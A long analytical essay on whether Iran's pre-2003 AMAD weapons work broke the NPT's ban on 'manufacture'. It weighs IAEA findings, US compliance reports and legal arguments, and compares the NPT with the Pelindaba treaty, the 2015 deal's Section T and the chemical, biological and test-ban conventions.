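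By 2015 the IAEA was less worried about these years. It accepted that Iran had modelled a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, but called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. It found that activities after 2003 "were not part of a coordinated effort", and it had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. American intelligence agencies have similarly held that Iran halted a coordinated programme in 2003 and that limited activities continued for several years, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

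Albright and colleagues, who have studied the 2018 archive closely, think this overstates the halt and that Iran's weapons effort continued after 2003 in a smaller and better disguised form. Their main example is Fordow, an enrichment plant Iran was building near Qom. They say it began as an AMAD project to make weapon-grade uranium and continued in secret until it was exposed in 2009. Iran told the IAEA that year that the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, a level used for reactor fuel.

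If Albright and colleagues are right, the 2003 order stopped much of the warhead work but not the effort to produce the material, which was the harder part. Their account relies on the archive. In its 2011 report, the IAEA only asked for more information about why Iran had chosen a defence site.

### The 2015 assessment

When Iran and six world powers concluded a nuclear deal in July 2015, Iran also agreed to answer the IAEA's remaining questions by mid-October so that the agency could issue a final assessment in December. During this process, Iran denied that either the AMAD plan or the Orchid Office had existed as part of a weapons programme, but it confirmed much of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved.

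The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. It said the work had gone no further than "feasibility and scientific studies" and gaining some of the technical skills and abilities a weapon would need. It also reported "no credible indications of the diversion of nuclear material" in connection with the possible weapons work.

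Both statements were carefully worded, and they reassured governments that wanted the deal to succeed. The conclusion about feasibility studies describes how far the work had gone, and Iran could still have firmly intended to go further. The conclusion about diversion depends on what inspectors had been able to find, and they had little chance of finding much at Parchin. The IAEA also said that any nuclear material available to AMAD would have been within the margin of error of its accounting, so the program could have had some without the accounting revealing it. On 15 December 2015 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, closed its consideration of the matter.

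### The undeclared sites

The IAEA returned to the subject after Israel seized the archive. In 2019 and 2020 its inspectors visited Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, three sites Iran had never declared, and found particles of man-made uranium at each. In November 2024 the agency's Board asked for a full account of any undeclared nuclear material, and the agency responded on 31 May 2025 with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

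*IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (Murphy, 2025), a Reuters article, quotes the IAEA report's central finding that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and possibly other sites were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of its activities used undeclared nuclear material. The report does not name the AMAD plan, but Albright and colleagues are surely right that this is the programme it describes.

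The IAEA found that Iran used a disc of natural uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources driven by explosives. Engineers put these sources into scaled-down implosion systems and set them off. Iran also carried out several explosive tests at Marivan that year, four of them with full-scale hemispherical systems. Around the end of 2003, it packed up the equipment at Varamin, a small uranium conversion plant. Some of this equipment, and possibly nuclear material, went to a warehouse yard at Turquzabad, where Iran kept such items until 2018.

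These findings are hard to reconcile with the 2015 assessment, in which the IAEA reported no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had already admitted. A secret conversion plant is part of such a fuel cycle. The IAEA now thinks the uranium in the neutron sources came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal that Iran had made at its Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. In 2011 inspectors noticed a discrepancy in the laboratory's uranium accounts, which the agency attributed in 2014 to measurement uncertainty. The 2015 statement on diversion could still be strictly true, because it was about the indications available then, but it is no longer good evidence that AMAD used no nuclear material.

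The amounts were small, and the uranium was not enriched. Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz began operating only in October 2003, shortly before the halt, so the plan was far from having fissile material. The explosives work was much further along. It included four full-scale tests, for which "feasibility and scientific studies" seems too mild a phrase. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA also found that Iran was preparing a "cold test", which fires a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapon-grade core and is commonly the last test before building a weapon. The agency doesn't know whether Iran carried it out.

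The IAEA's account was still not fully consistent in 2025. The report concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. When the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, addressed the Board on 9 June, he applied the same conclusion to Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad (IAEA, 2025). In 2023 Iran had offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium found at Marivan, and the agency stopped treating the site as an open question. But its view of what Iran did there had not changed, as it noted in an earlier report (IAEA, 2025).

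Iran rejected nearly all of the IAEA's findings in a reply circulated to all member states as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015 and that the new findings relied on fabricated Israeli documents. It said that Varamin had been a site for extracting sodium sulphate and that the explosions at Marivan had disposed of old munitions. It also complained that the IAEA had never raised the uranium disc or the neutron sources with it before publishing. If so, the procedural complaint is reasonable, though Iran's record of late and contradictory answers makes it less persuasive.

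The uranium particles are the main problem for the claim of forgery, since forged documents would not explain them. Iran says saboteurs probably planted the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israel has been widely blamed for killing nuclear scientists in Iran, including Fakhrizadeh in 2020. But Iran proposed this after years of other explanations, and by its own account was still gathering the supporting documents in June 2025.

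Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could not determine whether the nuclear material connected with these sites was still outside safeguards. Inspectors have had little chance to find out since, because almost all inspections in Iran stopped when the United States and Israel attacked the country in February 2026.

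## Did AMAD break Article II?

AMAD probably broke Article II, if the IAEA's 2025 findings are right and making parts for a bomb counts as manufacture. No international body has ruled on the question. The United States accused Iran of breaking Article II in 2005, called the issues unresolved in 2010 and declared them resolved in 2016. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service still said it was unclear whether Iran had violated the treaty.

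### AMAD under the Foster criteria

Foster named two clear cases of manufacture: building a prototype, and producing a component relevant only to a bomb. He judged everything else by its purpose. The table sorts the strands of AMAD on that basis, assuming the IAEA's findings are correct. The last column uses the much narrower reading in Joyner (2011), *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA*, which took "manufacture" to mean physically building a nuclear explosive device or, at the broadest, its component parts.

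| Strand | Useful only in a bomb? | Under Foster's criteria | On Joyner's broadest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal and core | A machined core would be, but Iran made none | Depends on purpose | Outside |
| Detonators | No, though other uses are few | Depends on purpose | Unclear |
| Multipoint initiation | Very nearly, for hemispheres sized to fit the warhead | Probably a forbidden component | Arguably covered |
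| Hydrodynamic tests | Stand-in core parts, probably; the chamber, no | Arguable for the parts; otherwise depends on purpose | Probably outside |
| Neutron initiator | Almost certainly, when explosives drive it | Forbidden component | Probably covered |
| Computer modelling | Models of an exploding core, probably | Depends on purpose, since a model is not a component | Outside |
| Missile re-entry vehicle | The IAEA thought only a nuclear payload fitted | Doubtful, but strong evidence of purpose | Outside |
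| Test-site preparation | Hard to say from the evidence | Depends on purpose | Outside |

The neutron source is the strongest evidence against Iran. Ordinary neutron sources have civil uses, but it is hard to think of a reactor or laboratory that needs one driven by explosives inside a scaled-down implosion system. The IAEA published its firm findings on this only in 2025, so most of the lawyers and officials quoted below did not have them when they made their arguments.

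The stand-in core parts are harder to judge. A tungsten copy of a bomb core can never go into a working bomb, so in ordinary language it isn't a component of one. But Foster spoke of components with "relevance" to a device, and the copy's only use is to show how the real core would behave.

The IAEA thinks Iran was also preparing for a cold test. Building the device for it would come very close to Foster's other example, an experimental bomb, although a defender of Iran could object that something incapable of a nuclear explosion is not a nuclear explosive device. Spies (2007), in *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, quotes the US diplomat Jackie Sanders, who told the 2005 NPT review conference that a state might build "an entire mockup of the non-nuclear shell" of a bomb while obeying every safeguards rule on nuclear material. Sanders offered this as an extreme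 hypothetical, but Iran may have come close to it two years earlier. Whether its engineers built the device probably matters more to the legal question than anything else the IAEA doesn't know about AMAD.

The missile work is different, because the NPT doesn't restrict missiles and a payload chamber is not part of an explosive. It still matters as evidence. If the missile papers are genuine, the match in size between the payload and the hemispherical charge makes it much harder to believe that the hemispheres were for conventional munitions or that the detonators were for handling explosives more safely. Under a purpose test, then, work that Article II doesn't forbid can help show that other work violated it.

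Article II also bans seeking or receiving help "in the manufacture" of a bomb, a clause that Joyner's essay leaves out. A state can break this clause just by receiving help, so the smuggling network's document on uranium metal and the foreign expert's reported help with explosives could both fall under it, even if Iran never asked for the document. It is harder to say whether advice about explosives counts as help in *manufacture*, because the treaty does not define the word.

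### The case for the narrow reading

Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, began with the dictionary, where "manufacture" means making goods from raw materials by hand or machine. He then argued that because the negotiators dropped "prepare for the manufacture" from the draft treaty, design, research and experiments must fall outside "manufacture". He also argued from practice that neither the IAEA nor the Security Council has criticised Japan or Germany for having the knowledge to build a bomb quickly.

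On that basis, Joyner concluded in November 2011 that the IAEA had presented no evidence of a breach, because it had not shown that Iran had built a device "or any of its components".

This went too far even on the evidence of the time. Iran agreed that it had built fast detonators, and the IAEA had reported a large hemispherical charge. Joyner could answer that these were not components of a nuclear device because they had other possible uses, but then he needs to know what they were for. A detonator made for an oil well and one made for a warhead may be physically identical, and only purpose makes one of them a bomb component. Joyner can't avoid the purpose test entirely unless he limits "manufacture" to the finished device, and Spies reports that the treaty's members don't accept a reading that narrow.

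The comparison with Japan and Germany is a good objection to a rule that punishes capability, but a weaker one to Foster's rule, because nobody has produced evidence that either country had a military office designing a warhead for a particular missile.

Joyner's best argument is about intent. He wrote that courts often infer what a defendant meant by an act already committed, but seldom if ever convict people for what they may do later. A state caught doing weapons research can nearly always say that it wanted the knowledge and had not decided to build anything.

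"Seldom if ever" is an exaggeration, since many countries punish attempts, conspiracies and the possession of tools for burglary. Yet legislators had to create those offences separately, and the NPT's drafters considered a similar ban on preparation and left it out. Joyner is right that this omission deserves some weight. The claim that Iran only wanted knowledge is also weaker for AMAD than for research in general, because Piotrowski's figure of five planned warheads, if it is right, describes a production target.

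Governments' later requests give Joyner some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that during the 2015 negotiations with Iran, negotiators wanted Iran to promise not to do nuclear weapons science, and some hoped to extend the promise to every non-nuclear-weapon state. They regretted that the Soviet wording on preparation had failed. Their regret suggests they doubted that the treaty already forbade preparation, though diplomats do sometimes restate an existing duty to make it easier to enforce.

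*Misinterpreting the NPT*, a review in Arms Control Today, described Joyner's 2011 book on the treaty as an advocate's brief that chose its facts selectively. His argument about "manufacture" deserves more serious consideration, because the treaty's text and drafting history leave room for it. Its main weakness is that it doesn't explain how to treat dual-use parts.

Iran relies more on denying the facts than on the definition of manufacture. After the Board's June 2025 resolution, the foreign ministry and the atomic energy organisation said in a joint statement, quoted by Iran International, that Iran had always honoured its safeguards commitments and that no IAEA report had found a diversion of nuclear material. Even if the claim about diversion were correct, it would not settle whether AMAD broke Article II, because most of the AMAD work needed no nuclear material.

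*Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, also makes a legal case for Iran, arguing that the United States itself first read the treaty narrowly. It cites Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, who explained that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". That is a fair point against treating all suspicious nuclear work as illegal, but it doesn't help with AMAD, where the dispute is over how much the word "manufacture" prohibits.

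### Judging intent

James Acton objects to the purpose test on grounds that don't depend on the wording of Article II. He thinks intent is impossible to determine in practice. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (Acton 2009), he observed that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions even though its inspectors do not and cannot assess them. Almost all nuclear technology is dual-use, so governments that argue about intent end up in irresolvable disputes over ambiguous activities. This makes decisive action less likely, and the rules lose credibility as a result.

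The strongest reply comes from Christopher Ford, who worked on treaty compliance at the State Department under George W. Bush. In *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, Ford (2010) argued that without a purpose test, a state may do anything with dual-use technology short of work on actual weapons, as long as inspectors are watching. He accepted that investigators will almost never find a memo ordering someone to build the bomb, so they have to infer purpose from other facts, but he thought some inferences were plainly better than others.

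Ford wanted governments to publish the signs they look for. The State Department had done this in 2005, when he worked there. Its list included secret facilities, front companies, unusually heavy security, repeated deception of inspectors, and a programme that made little sense for civil use but a lot of sense for weapons.

Such a list makes accusations easier to check, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. As Spies noted, a state could do everything on it without trying to get a bomb. It might want the prestige of an advanced technology or fuel for naval reactors, and governments fund many projects that look uneconomic to outsiders.

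A possible compromise is to put the burden of explanation on the state. Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, quote a proposal by the lawyer Eldon Greenberg, who would presume that an activity is for a weapon if it carries great risk, has no reasonable civilian justification and lies beyond effective safeguards. AMAD's explosives work fits this description rather well. Investigators would not need to know what Iranian officials intended, because they would judge Iran's explanations for the detonators by whether the accidents and oil wells it cited matched the dates of the work. They would still have to decide which justifications are reasonable, though, and Article II does not contain Greenberg's presumption.

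Acton's argument fits the dispute over Iran's enrichment better than the one over AMAD. A centrifuge plant is compatible with several intentions, and diplomats have argued for more than twenty years about which one Iran had for Natanz. In the AMAD dispute, the two sides disagreed about whether the warhead papers were real, but largely agreed on what the work would mean if it had happened. A ban on specific acts, with no mention of intent, would still have depended on whether the papers were real.

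### What the United States concluded

The State Department's 2005 compliance report is the clearest accusation any government has made under Article II. It mainly covered January 2002 to December 2003, almost exactly the years when AMAD was most active. The department considered what it called the "totality of the facts", including Iran's purpose, and concluded that Iran was trying to manufacture nuclear weapons and had sought and received help doing so.

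The Congressional Research Service quotes the department's reasons: the breadth of Iran's nuclear development, nearly twenty years of secrecy, hidden procurement, safeguards breaches and the lack of a good economic case for the programme. The department also mentioned other activities that "may exist" under purely military control, but it did not base its conclusion on detonators, neutron sources or missile drawings. So even this accusation was mostly about enrichment and concealment, and the case against AMAD itself was never the main one.

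In 2010 the department reported on 2004 to 2008 and said the issues behind the 2005 finding remained unresolved. Ford noticed that the explanation of Article II had shrunk from 639 words to 162. The new version still mentioned purpose and the totality of the facts but no longer listed warning signs. Ford also objected that the new report mentioned only the finding about foreign assistance, although the department had accused Iran under the manufacture clause as well.

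Ford thought the Obama administration had weakened the standard to avoid applying it to Iran. His view should be treated with some caution because he had helped run the policy he was defending. Part of the change also has a less political explanation, since the 2010 report covered years after the halt, when there was less warhead work to find. But that doesn't explain why officials removed their account of how they judged purpose, and Ford's complaint seems justified on that point.

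In June 2015 the State Department's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* still found Iran in violation of its NPT obligations but did not name an article in that finding. A year later the department said the issues behind its earlier findings had been resolved.

"Resolved" probably means that the nuclear deal was in force, the IAEA's Board had closed its file and Washington no longer wanted to pursue the matter. It can't sensibly mean that Iran had been innocent, because the official evidence for AMAD was better in 2016 than in 2005, when the United States found a violation. Between the two reports, the IAEA had concluded that Iran coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003.

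#### The 2007 Estimate

In late 2007, the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. Many people took this as clearing Iran.

The agencies defined that phrase in a footnote as weapon design and weaponization, together with *covert* uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared as civil. Iran was running roughly 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz by then, but none counted as part of a weapons programme because Iran had declared the plant.

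In 2005 the State Department had used the opposite definition, treating Iran's declared nuclear activities as part of the weapons programme. An agency using that definition could have accepted every fact in the 2007 Estimate and still written that the programme was continuing. New intelligence about the halt order was also an important reason for the change, but the Estimate's definition is why the headline could read "halted" while Iran was getting steadily closer to being able to make bomb material.

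Ford complained that officials kept repeating the headline without the footnote. He noted that senior intelligence officials had since described the halted work as perhaps "the least significant" portion of the effort. His own summary of the footnote was slightly inaccurate, because he said the halt applied only to outright weaponization and omitted the covert enrichment.

The omission matters because of the Fordow enrichment plant. The agencies judged that secret enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and probably had not restarted by mid-2007. However, *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford, 2012) cites satellite images that show construction at Fordow from 2002 to 2004, a pause, and more construction from 2006. Iran says it began the plant in 2007. If Albright and colleagues are right that Fordow started as part of AMAD, work that the agencies themselves defined as part of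 the weapons programme had already resumed when they reported that it had stopped.

The Estimate also had little bearing on whether Iran had broken Article II. The agencies said that until the halt, Iranian military entities had been working "under government direction to develop nuclear weapons". That nearly describes a violation under Foster's criteria, and stopping in 2003 would not undo it.

### Why the formal findings concern safeguards

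The IAEA's Board has twice found Iran in breach of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. These findings bear on Article III of the NPT, and only indirectly on Article II.

This is partly because the IAEA's Board has the authority to find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board reports its findings to the Security Council. The NPT has no such procedure for breaches of its own articles. The Congressional Research Service suggests that an NPT review conference could decide whether a member had broken the treaty, but these conferences normally work by consensus and Iran takes part in them.

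A safeguards breach is also much easier to prove. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance based on a report from November 2003. Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported in 1991, had secretly used some of it to test centrifuges, and had carried out undeclared experiments in laser enrichment and plutonium separation. The Board had to establish only whether Iran had declared the material, not what its motives were.

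Ford also suggests a political reason. Most governments were nervous about Article II because a violation seemed so "weighty". Iran could correct a safeguards breach by declaring what it had hidden, but there is no comparable way to correct an attempt to build a bomb.

Some lawyers expected safeguards to catch most Article II violations, because bombs need fissile material and a state trying to make one should sooner or later hide some. According to Spies, this was the prevailing view in 2007. AMAD only narrowly supports this view. Iran's engineers used undeclared uranium metal in their neutron sources, which would have been a safeguards breach whatever the sources were for. With a design that used no uranium, they could have run the same implosion tests without breaking any rule on nuclear material in that part of the work.

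In *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford, Joyner and Persbo, 2012), an exchange with Ford and the verification specialist Andreas Persbo, Joyner argued that the IAEA should not have been looking at any of this, because it may lawfully ask only whether a state has diverted the material it *declared*. By that standard Iran was in full compliance. That would be an odd standard for a safeguards agreement, because it would reward a state for declaring as little as possible. Persbo answered that Iran's agreement covers all nuclear material, declared or not. He compared the IAEA to a tax inspector, who checks that the income on a return is correct and may also check that none is missing.

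Persbo also defended the IAEA's interest in weapons work, which he regarded as a sign that nuclear material might have been misused. Iran's record supports his view. Ford recounts that Iranian officials initially told the agency it had no jurisdiction over the Kalaye Electric workshop because there had been no undeclared nuclear material in the country. Inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium at the workshop, and Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges. Inspectors would have missed this material if they had needed to prove it was present before asking to look.

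But Persbo was more cautious than Ford about Article II. He thought the safeguards breaches were proven, but that Iran's compliance with the NPT "has not been established" either way. Persbo (2012) later conceded that there was a legitimate debate over whether the Board should have used Article XII.C against Iran at all, since that article deals mostly with the IAEA's own projects.

In *IAEA Legal Standards* (Joyner, Ford and Persbo, 2012), a second round of the exchange, Joyner maintained that breaking a safeguards agreement does not in itself breach the treaty. The Security Council had taken a different view on Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret programme there, including several methods of enrichment and a site for developing and assembling weapons. In resolution 707, adopted in August 1991, the Council condemned Iraq's non-compliance with its safeguards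 agreement and said that this violated its NPT commitments.

Resolution 707 is probably the closest precedent for a formal ruling on AMAD, but the Council did not cite Article II or say at what point Iraq had begun to manufacture a weapon. It relied on a safeguards finding that the IAEA's Board had made the month before. Iraq had been defeated, inspectors were searching its laboratories, and the evidence of a bomb programme was far better than anything available on Iran in 2005. If the Council saw no need to interpret "manufacture" then, it is not surprising that nobody has since.

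The Council did less in Iran's case. It passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed restrictions, but it never declared Iran in violation of the NPT. It didn't need to, because the UN Charter lets it act against a threat to peace whether or not anyone has broken a treaty. The Board's 2005 resolution had already given the Council a basis for this approach. Besides the safeguards breaches, the Board cited an "absence of confidence" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, which is the kind of judgement about intentions that Acton warned against.

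The second non-compliance finding, on 12 June 2025, was much more closely related to AMAD. The Board adopted it by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, twelve days after the IAEA's report on the undeclared sites. But the breach it found was Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully with the investigation into undeclared material and activities. The Board asked Iran to explain the uranium particles and say where the material and contaminated equipment were now. It did not decide whether the neutron sources and implosion tests of 2003 had been lawful.

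## How else can the line be drawn?

AMAD would have been easier to judge under several other agreements than under the NPT. Two regional treaties forbid research on nuclear weapons, and the 2015 Iran deal barred Iran from specific experiments. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons define what they ban by its purpose, while the test-ban treaty deliberately leaves its main term undefined. Each approach settles some questions that "manufacture" leaves open. But under all of them, governments still have to ask what ambiguous work is for, and the broadest bans are among the hardest to check.

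### Bans that start with research

The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, opened for signature in April 1996 and took effect in July 2009, according to the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba*. In Article 3, each party promises "not to conduct research on, develop, manufacture, stockpile or otherwise acquire" any nuclear explosive device (Centre for International Law, *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty*, 1996). A party also may not seek help with such research or encourage anyone else to do it. The same opening words appear in the treaty that covers Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Central Asia CANWFZ Treaty*).

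These words cover even the low rungs of Alva Myrdal's ladder. In 1968 Australia's Defence Department was unsure whether the NPT allowed theoretical studies of implosion. Pelindaba would have prohibited them, because studying how to implode a bomb core is research on a bomb even if the government has no plan to build one.

The Treaty of Pelindaba's definition of a nuclear explosive device includes one "in unassembled and partly assembled forms", so a government can't keep a bomb in pieces and claim that it has none. Article 6 requires each party to declare "any capability for the manufacture of nuclear explosive devices", to destroy any devices it had already made, and to destroy or convert the plants for making them. The obvious example of a state with such obligations was South Africa, which had dismantled its small arsenal by 1991. The treaty doesn't define "capability". A broad reading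 would require a threshold state to declare itself, but a government with an enrichment plant would surely prefer a narrow reading.

Because Pelindaba's ban starts at research, its rule is clearer than the NPT's about warhead design but less clear about basic physics. Article 8 protects the peaceful use of nuclear science, so somebody still has to decide whether a study of shock waves or laser fusion is research *on* a bomb. Any ban on research has this difficulty, including the one in MIRI's draft superintelligence treaty.

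Verification is the weaker part of these treaties. Pelindaba relies on IAEA safeguards, and its second annex describes their purpose as verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to explosive devices or "for purposes unknown". A team that models a warhead on a computer or implodes a tungsten sphere diverts no nuclear material. Parties also send annual reports on their nuclear activities to the African Commission on Nuclear Energy, which handles complaints. The Central Asian treaty goes further by requiring the Additional Protocol, but neither treaty provides for routine inspections to look for weapons research.

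Pelindaba requires twelve months' notice to leave, while the NPT requires three. The longer period is useful because a threshold state that gave notice and immediately started building would still be bound by Pelindaba for at least six months after finishing its first bomb.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons draws the line somewhere between the NPT and the zone treaties. Its parties promise never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile" nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't mention research or define "develop". In ordinary use, development begins when people work towards a particular product, so the word covers engineers fitting a warhead into the nose of the Shahab 3 but not a physicist publishing on neutron transport. This treaty, too, relies on IAEA safeguards. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has Iran, although it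 voted to adopt the text.

Not every regional treaty is stricter than the NPT. Levite and Dalton point out that the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America, explicitly allows peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons.

### Section T and its list of forbidden work

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal knew roughly what Iran was supposed to have done, and they wrote a list to match. The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016) reproduces it as Section T of Annex I. Iran promised not to work on four things that "could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device":

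- computer models "to simulate nuclear explosive devices";
- "multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for a nuclear explosive device";
- streak cameras, framing cameras and flash X-ray cameras suitable for developing one, which engineers use to watch an explosive test;
- "explosively driven neutron sources" and specialised materials for them.

The ban covers designing, developing, acquiring and using each item, and also making the hardware. It therefore applies whatever stage the work has reached, so nobody has to decide where manufacture starts.

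Iran could still work on detonation systems and cameras if the work was monitored and the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants, approved it for non-nuclear purposes. The deal made no such exception for computer models and neutron sources, presumably because the negotiators couldn't think of a legitimate use for them.

The approval rule may be the best idea in Section T, because it changes when a state has to explain itself. Iran developed its detonators between 2000 and 2003, and in 2014 it gave inspectors a list of accidents to justify them. Under Section T, Iran would have had to give its reasons before testing several detonators together, when others could still check those reasons against a real mine or oil well.

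The word "suitable" makes this a test of capability. A detonation system that would work in a bomb needs approval even if its builders only want to break rock. But Section T does not specify how well a system must perform to be suitable. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, uses numerical thresholds for a similar purpose. Its control list includes detonator arrangements that set off more than 5,000 square millimetres of explosive surface within 2.5 microseconds. Thresholds like these are easier to apply, but designers can also use them to stay just outside the rule.

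Section T leaves out much of AMAD. It doesn't mention single detonators, missile payloads or test sites, and it restricts the cameras for hydrodynamic tests but not the tests themselves. Another part of the deal barred Iran from working on uranium metal, but only for 15 years, while Section T had no end date.

#### Could the IAEA verify it?

In other parts of the deal, Iran agreed to specific checks, such as giving inspectors an inventory of its centrifuge rotors and daily access to Natanz on request. But Section T contains no promise to declare anything or to let inspectors in. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said publicly that this limited what the agency could do, and asked the parties to clarify what they expected. Russia held that checking Section T was outside the IAEA's mandate. The United States, which left the deal the following May, wanted inspectors to check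 it.

The text gives some support to each side. The main text of the *JCPOA* (Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) asks the IAEA to "monitor and verify the voluntary nuclear-related measures". A Russian lawyer could argue that a promise about explosives and X-ray cameras isn't nuclear-related when no nuclear material is involved. But Annex I also lets the IAEA request access to undeclared sites to verify the absence of "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", which plainly include work that Section T forbids. These requests must not aim at interfering with military activities, which gives Iran an argument for delay but hardly puts every military site off limits.

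So the IAEA probably had the right to follow up a suspicion, but it had no routine way to find grounds for one. It could also have to wait up to 24 days for access, because Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree, the Joint Commission then had 7, and Iran had 3 more to comply. That delay is tolerable for an explosives chamber, which is hard to remove without the work showing up in satellite images. It is far too long for a computer model, because someone can copy the files and wipe the machine in an afternoon.

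*Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, which David Albright runs, argues that Iran probably broke the modelling ban after 2016. It also says such modelling is easy to disguise with cover stories that outsiders struggle to see through. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the ban, and a reason to be cautious about the institute's own conclusion.

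### Purpose first, lists second

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or otherwise acquiring chemical weapons. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

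The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may routinely visit, but not what is illegal. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a state may hold at most one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which the plastics industry makes in bulk, and a plant must declare it only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year.

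This arrangement covers chemical weapons that a list alone would have missed. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because water companies and factories use enormous amounts of it. Syrian forces still violated the convention when they dropped it on towns, because their purpose made it a weapon. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 wasn't on any schedule at the time either. Members added its chemical family the next year, but it already counted as a chemical weapon.

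The clause on types and quantities also partly answers James Acton's objection that nobody can determine intent. An inspector can compare a stock of chemicals with its stated purpose without knowing what an official was thinking. If a pesticide company owns a hundred times more of a chemical than it could sell, that mismatch is evidence of intent.

The same clause would help with only some nuclear work. Quantities are informative about enriched uranium, because a country with no reactors has no use for tonnes of fuel. They are less informative about weaponization, since a state needs only a few sets of explosive lenses to develop a bomb, and an inspector would have to rely on types instead. Types might have been enough for AMAD's hemispherical charges, whose size matched the missile payload but no munition that Iran was willing to describe.

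Inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but in its first 25 years no member did. Governments seem reluctant to make an accusation that an inspection might fail to confirm.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no schedules. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no inspectors and doesn't restrict research as such. A laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so one preparing an attack can claim that purpose.

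The Soviet Union helped to write this convention and then ran a very large biological weapons programme in violation of it, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The definition was clear enough, since everyone agreed that weaponizing smallpox and anthrax was illegal, but other governments couldn't see it happening. Negotiators later drafted a verification protocol, never concluded, that included procedures for clearing up ambiguous cases without a full inspection. In *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) thought these procedures worth borrowing. They also found that single facts, and even several together, rarely settle what a biological or chemical programme is for.

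### Leaving the term undefined

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define a nuclear explosion. When the Clinton administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said a formal definition was "unnecessary and would be problematic", according to *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (Garwin, 1997). Instead it listed examples of what the treaty allowed, such as hydrodynamic experiments with too little fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, laser fusion experiments and ordinary reactors.

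William Foster had handled "manufacture" in much the same way, but the omission causes less trouble here because most nuclear explosions are unmistakable and the treaty has a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors to detect them. Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, wrote that the negotiating history makes the permitted yield exactly zero. He thought the treaty was meant to ban any sudden release of nuclear energy that could serve as a weapon or lead to one.

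A literal definition of an explosion could have caused problems for fusion research. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy in a single shot, about as much energy as three quarters of a kilogram of TNT releases. A treaty that defined an explosion as any rapid release of fusion energy would have outlawed this shot, unless someone had thought in 1996 to include an exception.

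The vagueness does matter for very small tests. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Countries cannot reliably settle such a dispute with sensors, but they can offer some reassurance. The United States did so for two underground experiments in 1997 by using instruments that could detect a nuclear yield equal to less than a milligram of explosive. The treaty has still not entered into force.

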